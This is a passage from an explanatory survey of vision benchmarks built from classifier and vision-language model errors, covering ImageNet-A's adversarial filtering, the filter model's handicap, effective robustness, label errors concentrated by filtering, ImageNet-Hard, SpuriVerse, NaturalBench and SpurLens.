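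Their own benchmark, COVAR, comes closer to measuring that. An image editor placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 backgrounds each, and other versions changed only the scale, viewpoint or position. Changing the background lowered CLIP's accuracy by 23.8 points on average, with drops of over 50 points for some classes and almost none for others. However, the editor may also have damaged the objects, and some pairings, such as a locomotive in a living room, are stranger than any in CounterAnimal.

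*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses the CounterAnimal photographs differently, to test classifiers on two similar animals. In training, one animal might appear only on snow and the other only on grass, and most of the test reverses the pairing. CounterAnimal has photographs of ptarmigans and prairie chickens that show each bird on both backgrounds. On the reversed photographs, a classifier that uses only the background will give a predictable wrong answer, as with the cows and camels. The original comparison of easy and hard groups doesn't provide this. Ptarmigans may still be harder to recognise on grass for other reasons. Training a second classifier on the reversed pairing would help check this, because a ptarmigan on grass would then be bias-aligned but no easier to see.

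## ImageNet-A: photographs kept because a classifier got them wrong

CounterAnimal's photographs were all labelled by background, and a model's accuracy was then used to choose which backgrounds to compare. ImageNet-A was built without labels for backgrounds or any other cue. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs of ImageNet classes, deleted the ones that a classifier recognised, and chose a test set from the rest.

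This is called adversarial filtering, and the classifier whose errors determine which photographs stay is called the filter model. The word "adversarial" comes from adversarial examples, which are pictures that an attacker has altered to cause an error, but these photographs are unaltered. Language researchers were already filtering test questions to remove those that a simple cue could solve. They usually dropped only the easiest questions, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues kept only the hardest images.

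"Natural Adversarial Examples" presents the filter as a way to remove images that a network can classify using spurious cues. A network that relies on a cue usually classifies bias-aligned images correctly, so the filter deletes most of them. The remaining photographs include bias-conflicting ones, but also any that the filter model misclassified for another reason and any with a wrong label. The meaning of an ImageNet-A score depends on the size of each group.

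### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Hendrycks and colleagues picked 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They wanted any confusion between classes to be a serious mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a small one, such as taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They left out rare classes such as snow leopards, products that had changed a lot since 2012 such as iPods, common backdrops such as valleys, and classes that tend to appear together, such as bees and honeycombs. Four of Hard ImageNet's fifteen classes are on the list: balance beam, hockey puck, volleyball and baseball player.

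The photographs came from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and users' labels and tags provided each photograph's provisional class. ImageNet's own test set was too small to use, because filtering would have left some classes with no images.

The filter used two ResNet-50s, one with extra training on the 200 classes and the other an ordinary ImageNet network restricted to those classes. Each classified ten crops of every photograph. The filter removed a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, even when its top prediction was wrong.

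Some confusions, such as Persian cat and lynx, were far more common than others. A second step therefore kept at most 15 photographs of each confusion. Graduate students who had memorised the class list then chose clear photographs that showed only one of the classes. The final set has 7,500 images. For dragonflies, the numbers fell as follows:

| Step | Dragonfly photographs left |
|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
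| Filter with the two ResNet-50s | 8,925 |
| Limit of 15 per confusion | 1,452 |
| Choice by hand | 80 |

The filter kept 11% of the dragonflies, and the whole procedure kept about one in a thousand. Hendrycks and colleagues say they could have chosen hundreds more with more time. A score on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't estimate how often a network fails on dragonflies in general. The limit of 15 also gives a rare confusion nearly the same weight as a common one.

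The same team used a ResNet-50 to build a companion set, ImageNet-O. It has 2,000 images of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes that the network had assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. It tests whether a network's confidence drops on objects outside those classes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, cites an inspection that found an object from one of the 1,000 classes in 20% of these images.

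### Scores since 2019

Ordinary networks recognise at least 90% of the usual ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes. Guessing would give 0.5%. These are results on ImageNet-A from the 2021 revision of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper:

| Network and training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 1.68 |
| ResNet-50, new ordinary training run | 2.17 |
| ResNet-50, CutMix (pastes parts of pictures into others) | 7.3 |
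| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 11.41 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05 |
| Res2Net-152, a later design | 22.4 |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many pictures as ordinary ImageNet, added nine points of accuracy. A better network design added more. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students would get about 90% right.

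They also trained a ResNet-50 on four fifths of ImageNet-A itself, and it still recognised less than 2% of the remaining fifth. If a few misleading cues explained most of the errors, this training should have stopped the network from relying on them. But four fifths of the set is only about 30 photographs per class, so the result is weak evidence against that explanation.

Hendrycks and colleagues say their images "transfer" to networks that weren't used in the filtering. Basart (2021), a co-author, defines this in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* to mean that a new model does not do significantly better than the filter model. DenseNet-121 meets this definition, with 2.16% accuracy. DeiT-base does significantly better than the filter model, though it also loses most of its usual accuracy.

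Networks trained on much larger collections soon did far better. By 2020, a network called EfficientNet-L2 had reached 83.7%, a score cited in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li et al., 2021). Meta's *Perception Encoder* (2025), a family of models trained on images and text, averaged 86.6% on a group of ImageNet robustness tests without being trained on ImageNet's labels. Researchers still use ImageNet-A. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a method meant to steer vision transformers away from spurious correlations and lists ImageNet-A among five standard tests.

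Some of the high scores may come from models that had already seen the photographs, which were all public on the web. Li and colleagues warn that pictures collected from the internet may come from the same sources as ImageNet-A. A model trained on hundreds of millions of web images could have seen some of the benchmark's photographs with the same tags.

### The filter model's handicap

Two classifiers could each misclassify 200 of 1,000 photographs, including 100 that both misclassify. On a test set made of the first classifier's errors, the first would score 0% and the second 50%, although they are equally accurate on the original 1,000. A test set made of the second classifier's errors would reverse the scores.

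Write *E*<sub>A</sub> for the photographs that the filter model A gets wrong and *E*<sub>B</sub> for those that another model B gets wrong. The score of B on the filtered set is

$$\mathrm{acc}_B(E_A) = 1 - \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A|}$$

A classifier's score on the filtered test depends only on the errors it shares with the first classifier. Suppose a third classifier gets 900 of the 1,000 photographs right, and all 100 of its errors are among the first classifier's 200. It scores 50% on the filtered test, the same as the second classifier, which makes twice as many errors on the full set.

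A newly trained ResNet-50 scored only 2.17% on the photographs that the ResNet-50 used as the filter got wrong, because training the same design twice on the same pictures produces very similar mistakes. The rules about ten crops and 15% confidence also removed most of the photographs on which the two models might have differed.

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, built a test with a different filter model, which makes the handicap easy to see. They started from seven test sets with ImageNet classes, including ImageNet itself, ImageNet-A and a set of sketches. They made 324 zoomed versions of each image, using 36 scales and nine positions, and kept the image only if CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified every version. After they had removed images with doubtful labels, 10,980 remained. Here is how six networks did on ordinary ImageNet and on both filtered sets:

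| Network | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A, filtered with ResNet-50 (%) | ImageNet-Hard, filtered with CLIP ViT-L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16 | 1.75 | 7.34 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.45 | 1.37 | 10.86 |
| VGG-16 | 71.37 | 2.69 | 12.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75 | 0.21 | 14.74 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75 | 9.64 | 18.52 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03 | 71.28 | 1.86 |

CLIP scores 70 points higher than AlexNet on ImageNet-A but lower on ImageNet-Hard, even though AlexNet dates from 2012 and is much less accurate on ordinary photographs. The other five networks rank in the same order on ImageNet-Hard as on ImageNet, apart from the tie at the top. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 falls from joint first to last.

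Models related to the filter model are also at a disadvantage, as they were on CounterAnimal. A higher-resolution version of CLIP scored 2.02% on ImageNet-Hard, and all 68 models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, scored below 16%. EfficientNet-L2 scored highest, at 39.00%.

A new training method can therefore raise a ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A just by making its errors different from the filter's. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this by comparing each method with a newly trained ResNet-50. CutMix raised the score from 2.17% to 7.3%, but some of that gain could still come from this effect, since CutMix changes the training pictures more than a new run does.

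### Plotting ordinary accuracy against shifted accuracy

A network may also do better on a difficult test only because it is better at classifying photographs in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses a plot to separate this general improvement from robustness. Each point shows one network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on a "shifted" test set, meaning one collected in a different way, on the vertical axis. The paper evaluates 204 networks.

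One of their shifted sets was ImageNetV2, which three of them had earlier helped collect by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. All the networks trained on ImageNet without special measures scored lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. But when the two accuracies were plotted against each other, these networks lay almost exactly on a line, so a network's accuracy on ImageNet was enough to predict its accuracy on ImageNetV2.

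The line is straight only after a change of scale. Taori and colleagues replaced each accuracy *p* with its logit, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is a much bigger step than going from 50% to 55%, which makes sense because the first step halves the errors. With *x* for ordinary accuracy and β(*x*) for the shifted accuracy that the line predicts, the fit is

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = a\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b$$

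The effective robustness of a network *f* is its height above this line, measured in accuracy:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{2}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{1}(f))$$

Here acc₁ is ordinary accuracy and acc₂ is shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues compare a network whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under the shift with one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher shifted accuracy but loses 14 points instead of 5. If the line predicts shifted accuracies of 70% for the first network and 82% for the second, their effective robustness is +5 and −6 points.

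A training method can also raise effective robustness merely by lowering ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data when a method is added to a given network. A useful method should have positive values of both. Few methods achieved this on natural photographs, and the main exception was training on larger and more varied data.

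ImageNet-A looks different on this plot because its points form a line that bends at ResNet-50, so Taori and colleagues had to fit the two sides separately. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Above ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A.

The filter explains this shape, because it kept only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Weaker networks recognise few of these, since ResNet-50 also recognises most of the photographs they can. Stronger networks recognise more of them. On test sets collected without a filter, the initial drop in accuracy was smaller, but later networks closed the gap more slowly. Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering doesn't necessarily produce a harder test.

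SWAG is a filtered test of common-sense reasoning in text. When it appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later a new language model, BERT, reached 86%.

The bend also makes effective robustness hard to interpret on ImageNet-A. CLIP ViT-L/14 and ResNet-50 are about equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but CLIP is 71 points ahead on ImageNet-A. In Taesiri and colleagues' results on test sets built without a filter model, CLIP led ResNet-50 by 30 points on ObjectNet (household objects in unusual poses and places), 35 on sketches and 52 on a set of drawings, toys and other renditions. CLIP is clearly more robust than ResNet-50 on all of these sets. Its lead is larger on ImageNet-A probably in part because ResNet-50 was the filter. ViT-B/32, which was also trained on ImageNet and is as accurate as ResNet-50 there, beats ResNet-50 by nine points on ImageNet-A.

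### How much of the difficulty comes from spurious cues?

Hendrycks and colleagues looked at tens of thousands of filtered photographs and found many errors that suggest the networks relied on background cues. Networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks, leafy branches with capuchin monkeys, and bird feeders with hummingbirds. Spurious ImageNet later tested the bird feeder association directly.

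Networks also made errors unrelated to the background, such as mistaking thin radiating lines for a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders) and bicycles for tricycles. They relied heavily on colour and texture. In a series of frames showing a swimming alligator, the predicted class changed between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

These examples don't show how common each kind of error is. Filtering can greatly raise the share of bias-conflicting photographs and still leave them in the minority. Suppose that 4% of the downloads for a class are bias-conflicting, and that the filter model fails on 60% of those and 9% of the others. The photographs kept then amount to 2.4% plus 8.6% of the downloads, or 11%, the same share as for the dragonflies. Bias-conflicting photographs make up 22% of those kept, more than five times their original share, but the model failed on the remaining 78% for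 other reasons. These failure rates are invented, and ImageNet-A has no cue labels from which to calculate the real ones.

Li and colleagues tried to measure the influence of the background. They first produced saliency maps for a network called ResNeXt-50 on 100 random ImageNet-A photographs, 6% of which it classified correctly. In about 70% of its errors, the region highlighted as contributing most to the answer lay entirely outside the object. However, the tests on Hard ImageNet showed that saliency maps are a rough guide, and the highlighted region could contain a different object that the network had identified correctly.

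Next, ten volunteers drew a rectangle around the labelled object in every photograph, and Li and colleagues cropped the photographs to these rectangles.

| Network | Whole photograph (%) | Cropped to the object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 25.17 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85 | 34.80 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09 | 49.29 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73 | 59.63 |

Cropping also enlarges the object, because the crop is scaled up to the size of the original input. To separate this effect from that of removing the background, Li and colleagues sorted the crops by size and gave ResNet-50 smaller pictures, in which the object was about as large as it had been in the whole photograph. Accuracy was then 16.94%. They attribute these 17 points mainly to removing the background, and the other 8 to the larger object.

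ResNet-50 scored zero on the original photographs only because they were chosen for its mistakes, so almost any change to them could have raised its score. EfficientNet-B7 gives a better measure of the effect of cropping. Li and colleagues also gave it smaller pictures after cropping, to offset the change in object size. Cropping raised the ordinary version's accuracy by 11 percentage points and that of the version trained with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training, by 15. These gains equal 18% and 27% of the errors the two versions had made on whole photographs.

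Not all of that improvement comes from removing spurious cues. Li and colleagues distinguish three problems with the backgrounds: they are unusual for the object, cluttered with other things, or so large that the object is tiny. A stingray on a beach is a bias-conflicting image in the usual sense. A pug beside a basketball is a different problem, because "basketball" correctly describes part of the picture. Cropping removes both the beach and the basketball, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from removing each.

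Much of the difficulty remains without the background. Li and colleagues built ImageNet-A-Plus from 3,286 photographs that ResNet-50 still misclassified when they were cropped to the object. They then restored just enough background for each object to fill about its usual share of the picture. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp recognised 49.57% of these. Two people who had practised on the classes recognised 79.5% and 76.7% of a sample of 600, and at least one of them was right on 92%. Most of the objects were therefore recognisable, and the remaining errors presumably come from odd poses, hidden parts, poor light and confusing textures.

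Taesiri and colleagues found similar evidence when they enlarged every ImageNet-A photograph and kept only the centre. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.09% to 14.58%, and the accuracy of ViT-B/32, which was not used to filter the photographs, rose from 9.64% to 24.69%. Many of the objects are evidently small and close to the centre, and standard processing leaves too few pixels for them. Taesiri and colleagues warn that a network could score higher on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom in on the centre instead of to recognise unusual objects.

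They report a more striking number, but it is harder to interpret. ResNet-50 recognised 66.68% of ImageNet-A in at least one of the 324 zoomed versions. With 200 classes and 324 independent random guesses, though, the chance of being right at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{200}\right)^{324} \approx 80\%$$

A network's answers to 324 versions of one photograph are far from independent, so its score could easily fall below this. But with so many attempts, one correct answer is little evidence that the network can recognise the object. The single enlargement is the better test because it gives each network only one attempt.

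Another approach is to sort the wrong answers by type, as Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) do in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*. Their program first checks for milder explanations, such as overlapping definitions, a second object with no label, or two very similar classes. If it finds none, it attributes the error to a spurious correlation when the predicted class is absent from the picture but often occurs with a class that is present. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, spurious correlations affected man-made objects much more than animals and plants. The criterion depends on which classes occur together, so it could miss a cue such as snow, which isn't an ImageNet class.

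### Filters collect wrong labels

A mislabelled photograph is very likely to pass the filter, because a network that recognises the object correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 1% of the 81,413 dragonfly downloads, or 814 photographs, showed something else, and all of them passed the filter. They would make up 9% of the 8,925 photographs that passed. If the students had picked 80 of those at random, about seven would have been mislabelled.

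Guo writes the relation as

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

where π is the share of wrong labels before filtering, *c* is the share of the wrongly labelled images that survive, *f* is the share of all images that survive, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors. For the dragonflies, π is 1%, *c* is 100% and *f* is 11%.

In practice *c* is below 100%. Guo applied a version of ImageNet-A's rule, with one ResNet-50 instead of two, to the 10,000 ordinary ImageNet validation images of the 200 classes. Other researchers had relabelled these images by hand, so Guo could check which labels were wrong. The filter kept 2.3% of the images and raised the share of wrong labels from 6.5% to 24.1%. The formula then gives 8.5% for *c*. Only 1.9% of the correctly labelled images survived, so a wrongly labelled image was about 4.6 times as likely to survive. At the same ratio, filtering would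 raise a 1% error rate among the dragonfly downloads to about 4%.

Filtering removed many wrongly labelled images because the network had only 200 classes to assign. If a picture shows something outside those classes, the network still has to assign one of them, which may match the label.

Manual selection seems to have removed many of these errors from ImageNet-A. One annotator labelled 200 of its images for Guo without seeing any model's answers, and marked 60 as unclear. Of the other 140, 10% had a wrong label (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). That is well below the 24% that the filter alone produced, though on a different collection of photographs, and close to the 11.1% that Guo gives for ImageNet's whole validation set. The unclear images make this estimate very uncertain, since the error rate across all 200 images would be 7% if all 60 had correct labels and 37% if all 60 had wrong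 ones.

Other checks found fewer errors. Li and colleagues' volunteers rejected 127 photographs, or 1.7%, because the photographs showed several classes or nobody could find the object. One photograph labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance, and some labelled "cucumber" showed eyeshades. But the volunteers knew the label before they looked, which makes a doubtful label easier to accept. Guo also used two recent AI models to check the labels. Both flagged 4.0% of a larger sample as mislabelled, but they flagged only one of the errors that the annotator had found.

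The comparison with ordinary ImageNet depends on what counts as an error in that dataset. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) first estimated that 6% of ImageNet's validation labels were wrong, then raised the estimate to nearly 20% after experts also reviewed images that its error-finding program had not flagged.

If a tenth of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would score about 90%, which is also the estimated score for the graduate students. A model could score higher by agreeing with wrong labels, for instance if it had been trained on the same web photographs with the same tags. Differences between models that score close to 90% may therefore have little to do with how well they recognise objects.

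ImageNet-Hard has more of these errors, even though Taesiri and colleagues removed 2,280 images with debatable labels. They estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. About half of the set comes from ImageNet's validation images. Guo checked most of these against the newer labels and found that 32% of those checked had no correct answer. The single annotator judged 41% of the labels in a sample from the other sources to be wrong.

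Correcting the labels changed the models' scores more than their ranking. On the half that comes from ImageNet, Guo dropped images that show no ImageNet class and counted an answer as correct only if it named a class in the picture. The best model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it gained some correct answers and lost others that had matched a wrong label. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

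Conclusions about robustness were less stable. On ImageNet-Hard, models trained on images and text, such as CLIP, had an average effective robustness of −3.7 points with the original labels and +2.1 with corrected labels. On the half with human corrections, it rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but stayed negative, as one would expect on a test filtered using CLIP.

Filtering with more models makes a test harder but also concentrates label errors. When Guo kept the validation images that one ResNet-50 misclassified, 28% had a wrong label, compared with 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers in a group misclassified. Only 11% of the second set were the images a benchmark builder wants, correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier named anything that was there. Filtering with vision-language models carries the same risk.

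Checking the labels after filtering leaves a much smaller test that is still difficult. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong and tested 36 other models on them, which averaged 22% accuracy. Two separate relabelling projects agreed that 444 of the images showed the labelled class and no other, and the same 36 models averaged 44% on those.

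## SpuriVerse, NaturalBench and Humanity's First Exam: errors of vision-language models turned into tests

The classifiers tested on ImageNet-A choose from a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and gives a written answer. The question may be about the weather, what somebody is doing or how many mugs are on a table, so there is no fixed set of classes to combine with cues into groups. The training data are also too large for anyone to label every possible cue. Researchers therefore still start from models' mistakes, but some now also test whether a cue caused the mistake.

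### SpuriVerse: from 11,225 errors to 124 cues

SpuriVerse, the benchmark from *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, began with four existing sets of multiple-choice questions about pictures. The team narrowed these down in stages:

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answers the questions | 55,911 |
| Its answer is wrong | 11,225 |
| GPT-4o, shown the mistake, attributes it to a spurious cue | 1,717 |
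| Human reviewers agree, and correct the description of the cue if necessary | 194 |
| The cue lowers accuracy on synthetic pictures | 124 |

The last stage is a counterfactual check, which compares what a model answers when the cue is there with what it answers when the cue is missing. Suppose that a photograph shows somebody holding an umbrella in bright sunshine, and GPT-4o answers that the weather is rainy. GPT-4o then writes one sentence describing a scene in which the right answer is "sunny", and a second sentence that adds an umbrella to the scene. The image generator Stable Diffusion draws ten pictures from each sentence, and people check that the pictures match. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max) answer the original question about all twenty. The team kept a question if

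$$\max_{f}\left[\mathrm{Acc}_f(\text{without cue}) - \mathrm{Acc}_f(\text{with cue})\right] \geq 0.3$$

where *f* runs over the three models. One model that loses at least 30 points is enough. Each of the 124 remaining cues comes with its original photograph and the ten synthetic pictures that contain the cue, which makes 1,364 questions.

Adversarial filtering, as used for ImageNet-A, keeps a photograph whether the model failed because of a spurious cue, a tiny object or a wrong label. The counterfactual check removes most errors not caused by a cue. For example, if GPT-4o misread the weather because the photograph was blurred, adding an umbrella to clear pictures should make little difference to its answers. Errors due to wrong labels should also be removed, because the generated scenes match the recorded answer, so a model should do equally well with and without the cue.

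The check has three weaknesses. Stable Diffusion draws new pictures instead of editing the original, so the two sets of ten may differ in more than the umbrella. A drop in accuracy shows only that the cue can mislead a model in such scenes, not that it caused the error on the original photograph. Ten pictures per set is also a small sample. A model that is right half the time whatever the picture shows will lose 30 points or more by luck in 13% of cases, and with three models, the chance that at least one does so is up to 35%. Since 64% of the candidates passed, luck can't explain most of the passes, but some of the 124 cues may have no real effect.

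The 124 cues come from about 1% of GPT-4o's errors, but this isn't an estimate of how many errors such cues cause, because the human reviewers saw only cues that GPT-4o had named. The team uses the term "spurious" more broadly than usual. A third of the cues are objects that commonly occur together, such as ski poles that make a model answer "skiing" about people who are walking. The largest category, at 37%, is "visual predominance", in which the model bases its answer on something more striking than the subject of the question. A few cases are look-alikes, such as a mannequin mistaken for a person.

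### Scores on SpuriVerse and the effect of fine-tuning

The team tested 15 models on the original photographs, the synthetic pictures with the cue, and random questions from the same four sources. Guessing would score 40.7%.

| Model | Original photographs (%) | Synthetic pictures with the cue (%) | Random questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
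| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |

All 15 models scored below chance on the original photographs, though the best two, at 37.9%, were within sampling error of chance on a test of 124 questions. GPT-4o scored only 15% because it served as the filter model and had already answered every one of these questions incorrectly. It presumably got some right this time because its answers vary from run to run. The other models may share many of its errors, so scores below chance aren't by themselves evidence of a cue. The gap between these scores and those on the random questions isn't either, because the random questions may be easier. The best evidence is still the comparison of synthetic pictures with and without the cue, which the team used to select the questions.

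Warnings helped somewhat. When the team told the models that the picture might contain misleading features and asked them to describe these first, GPT-4o's score on the original photographs rose from 16.1% to 41.9% and Qwen2.5-VL 7B's rose from 37.9% to 51.6%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without the warning improved GPT-4o's score less and did not improve Qwen's.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The team split the cues so that no model was tested on cues it had trained on, and averaged the results over five such splits.

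| Fine-tuned on | Original photographs, new cues: Llama / Qwen (%) | Random questions: Llama / Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 / 35.2 | 73.4 / 81.2 |
| Original photographs | 59.2 / 45.6 | 66.5 / 81.4 |
| Synthetic pictures with cues | 80.0 / 78.4 | 56.8 / 67.2 |
| Synthetic pictures and random questions | 71.2 / 64.8 | 64.7 / 74.5 |
| Random questions | 48.8 / 34.4 | 71.2 / 79.8 |

Training on synthetic pictures roughly doubled accuracy on cues the models had not trained on, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. The team concludes that models can learn a general habit of looking past a dominant cue, and that they rely on such cues for some of their ordinary accuracy. But a model could instead learn simply to reject the answer suggested by the most striking thing in the picture, because that answer is wrong in every synthetic training picture. This would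 raise its score on SpuriVerse and lower it wherever the obvious answer is right. Also training on synthetic pictures without the cue would help to tell these explanations apart, because a model that always rejects the obvious answer would get those pictures wrong.

*Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) reports that ordinary end-to-end training on reasoning tasks slightly lowered Qwen2.5-VL's SpuriVerse score, by 2.7 to 2.9 points.

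### NaturalBench: two pictures, two questions

One of the four sources for SpuriVerse was *NaturalBench* (2024), which deals with a different cue, the wording of the question. In MME, an older benchmark, the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is "yes" 97.5% of the time. A model can learn such patterns without seeing any pictures. *NaturalBench* fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on only the text from half of each of six popular benchmarks. Given only the text of the other half, GPT-3.5 scored well above chance and sometimes matched a model that had the pictures.

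NaturalBench prevents this by asking each question about two pictures with opposite answers. The team searched captioned photographs for pairs that CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, had matched with each other's captions. These pairs tend to look alike and have similar captions. For each pair, the team had ChatGPT write two questions from the captions, one with the answer "yes" for the first picture and "no" for the second, and one with the answers reversed. Two people answered each question about each picture, with "unanswerable" as an option, and the team kept it only if both gave the expected answer. The English part has 7,600 combinations of a picture and a question, in 1,900 groups of four.

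In an invented example, one photograph shows two hikers side by side looking at a lake, and the other shows two people talking across a table:

| Question | Hikers | People at a table |
|---|---|---|
| Are the two people looking in the same direction? | yes | no |
| Are the two people facing each other? | no | yes |

A model that always answers "yes" gets two of the four answers right. So does a model that answers from the wording alone, because its answer to each question is right for one picture and wrong for the other. Both models have a plain accuracy of 50%, so NaturalBench adds stricter scores. Question accuracy counts a question only if the model answers it correctly for both pictures, so both of these models would score zero. Image accuracy requires both questions about one picture to be answered correctly, and group accuracy requires all four answers to be right. Random guessing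 would score 25% on question and image accuracy and 6.25% on group accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Question accuracy (%) | Image accuracy (%) | Group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 |
| o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 68.9 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 14.8 |

Much of the drop from left to right comes from requiring several correct answers at once. If a model's errors were independent and equally likely everywhere, an accuracy of 86.1% would give a question accuracy of 0.861², or 74.1%, and a group accuracy of 0.861⁴, or 55.0%. o3's scores are almost exactly these. For LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, the same calculation gives a question accuracy of 47.5%, but the model scores 39.6%. It must often give the same answer for both pictures, which gets one right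 but earns no point for the question. GPT-4o falls short by only about two percentage points. Differences in difficulty between questions raise question accuracy relative to this calculation, so the comparison can hide some repeated answers.

NaturalBench measured the tendency more directly, using the probability a model assigns to each answer. It shifted the threshold for "yes" until the model had to give different answers for the two pictures. GPT-4o's question accuracy rose from 65.0% to 94.0%, so the model nearly always gave "yes" a higher probability for the right picture, even when it would have answered "yes" to both. The new score depends on knowing that the answers differ, which a user's single question doesn't reveal, and it raises the score for guessing from 25% to 50%.

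The pairing also exposes reliance on some visual cues. If a model answers from something that both photographs contain, such as a mountain, it will give the same answer twice and get one wrong. But a cue that appears in only one picture may happen to lead to the right answer. A wrong answer also doesn't show which cue, if any, the model used. Models did especially badly on comparisons and on which way people face, and these errors may be failures of perception rather than reliance on a cue. The team didn't select questions that a particular question-answering model got wrong, but many of the models they tested use a version of CLIP to process pictures, so pairs that confuse CLIP may be harder for them than for other models.

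### SpurLens: ranking photographs by the presence of a cue

*SpurLens* starts from a list of possible cues instead of a list of errors. Like *Spuriosity Rankings*, it sorts photographs by the strength of a cue, but it needs no human judgements about a network's features. GPT-4 proposes 32 objects or background elements that often appear with a given object, such as a fire hydrant. Filters then remove suggestions that are part of the object, such as a laptop's screen, or hard to detect, such as sunlight. The object detector OWLv2 searches every photograph for each remaining cue, and *SpurLens* ranks the photographs by the detector's confidence.

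The method takes the *K* highest-ranked and *K* lowest-ranked photographs, with *K* at 50 or 100, and asks the model in three wordings whether it sees the object. The gap for a cue is

$$\mathrm{Gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{cue present}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{cue absent})$$

The team calculated this gap separately for photographs with and without the object. When the object is present, a positive gap means that the model misses it more often without the cue. When the object is absent, a positive gap means that the cue makes the model report an object that isn't there, which researchers call hallucination. For each kind of object, the team reported the cue with the largest gap.

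These are average shares of "yes" answers on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled kinds of object:

| Model | Object and cue (%) | Object, no cue (%) | Cue, no object (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
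| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

Every model missed more objects when the cue was absent and reported more than four times as many nonexistent objects when it was present. LLaVA, for example, often reported a bird in images that showed only a bird feeder, the same cue that misled ImageNet classifiers on Spurious ImageNet.

Picking the largest of many gaps overstates its size. With 50 photographs at each end and an accuracy of 90%, a single gap has a standard error of about six points, so the largest of twenty would be well above zero even if no cue mattered. The SpurLens team compared its gaps with a random baseline and found them statistically significant. People also agreed with the detector about whether the cue was present in 93% of the COCO photographs they checked and 90% of the ImageNet ones.

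The results for objects that models miss have the same weakness as other tests built by sorting photographs. A hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or worse lit, so the setting may not be what causes the error. Hallucinations are stronger evidence, as on Spurious ImageNet, because the object is absent. Identifying them depends on complete labels, so the team left out keyboards, dining tables and sports balls, which often appear unlabelled in COCO images.

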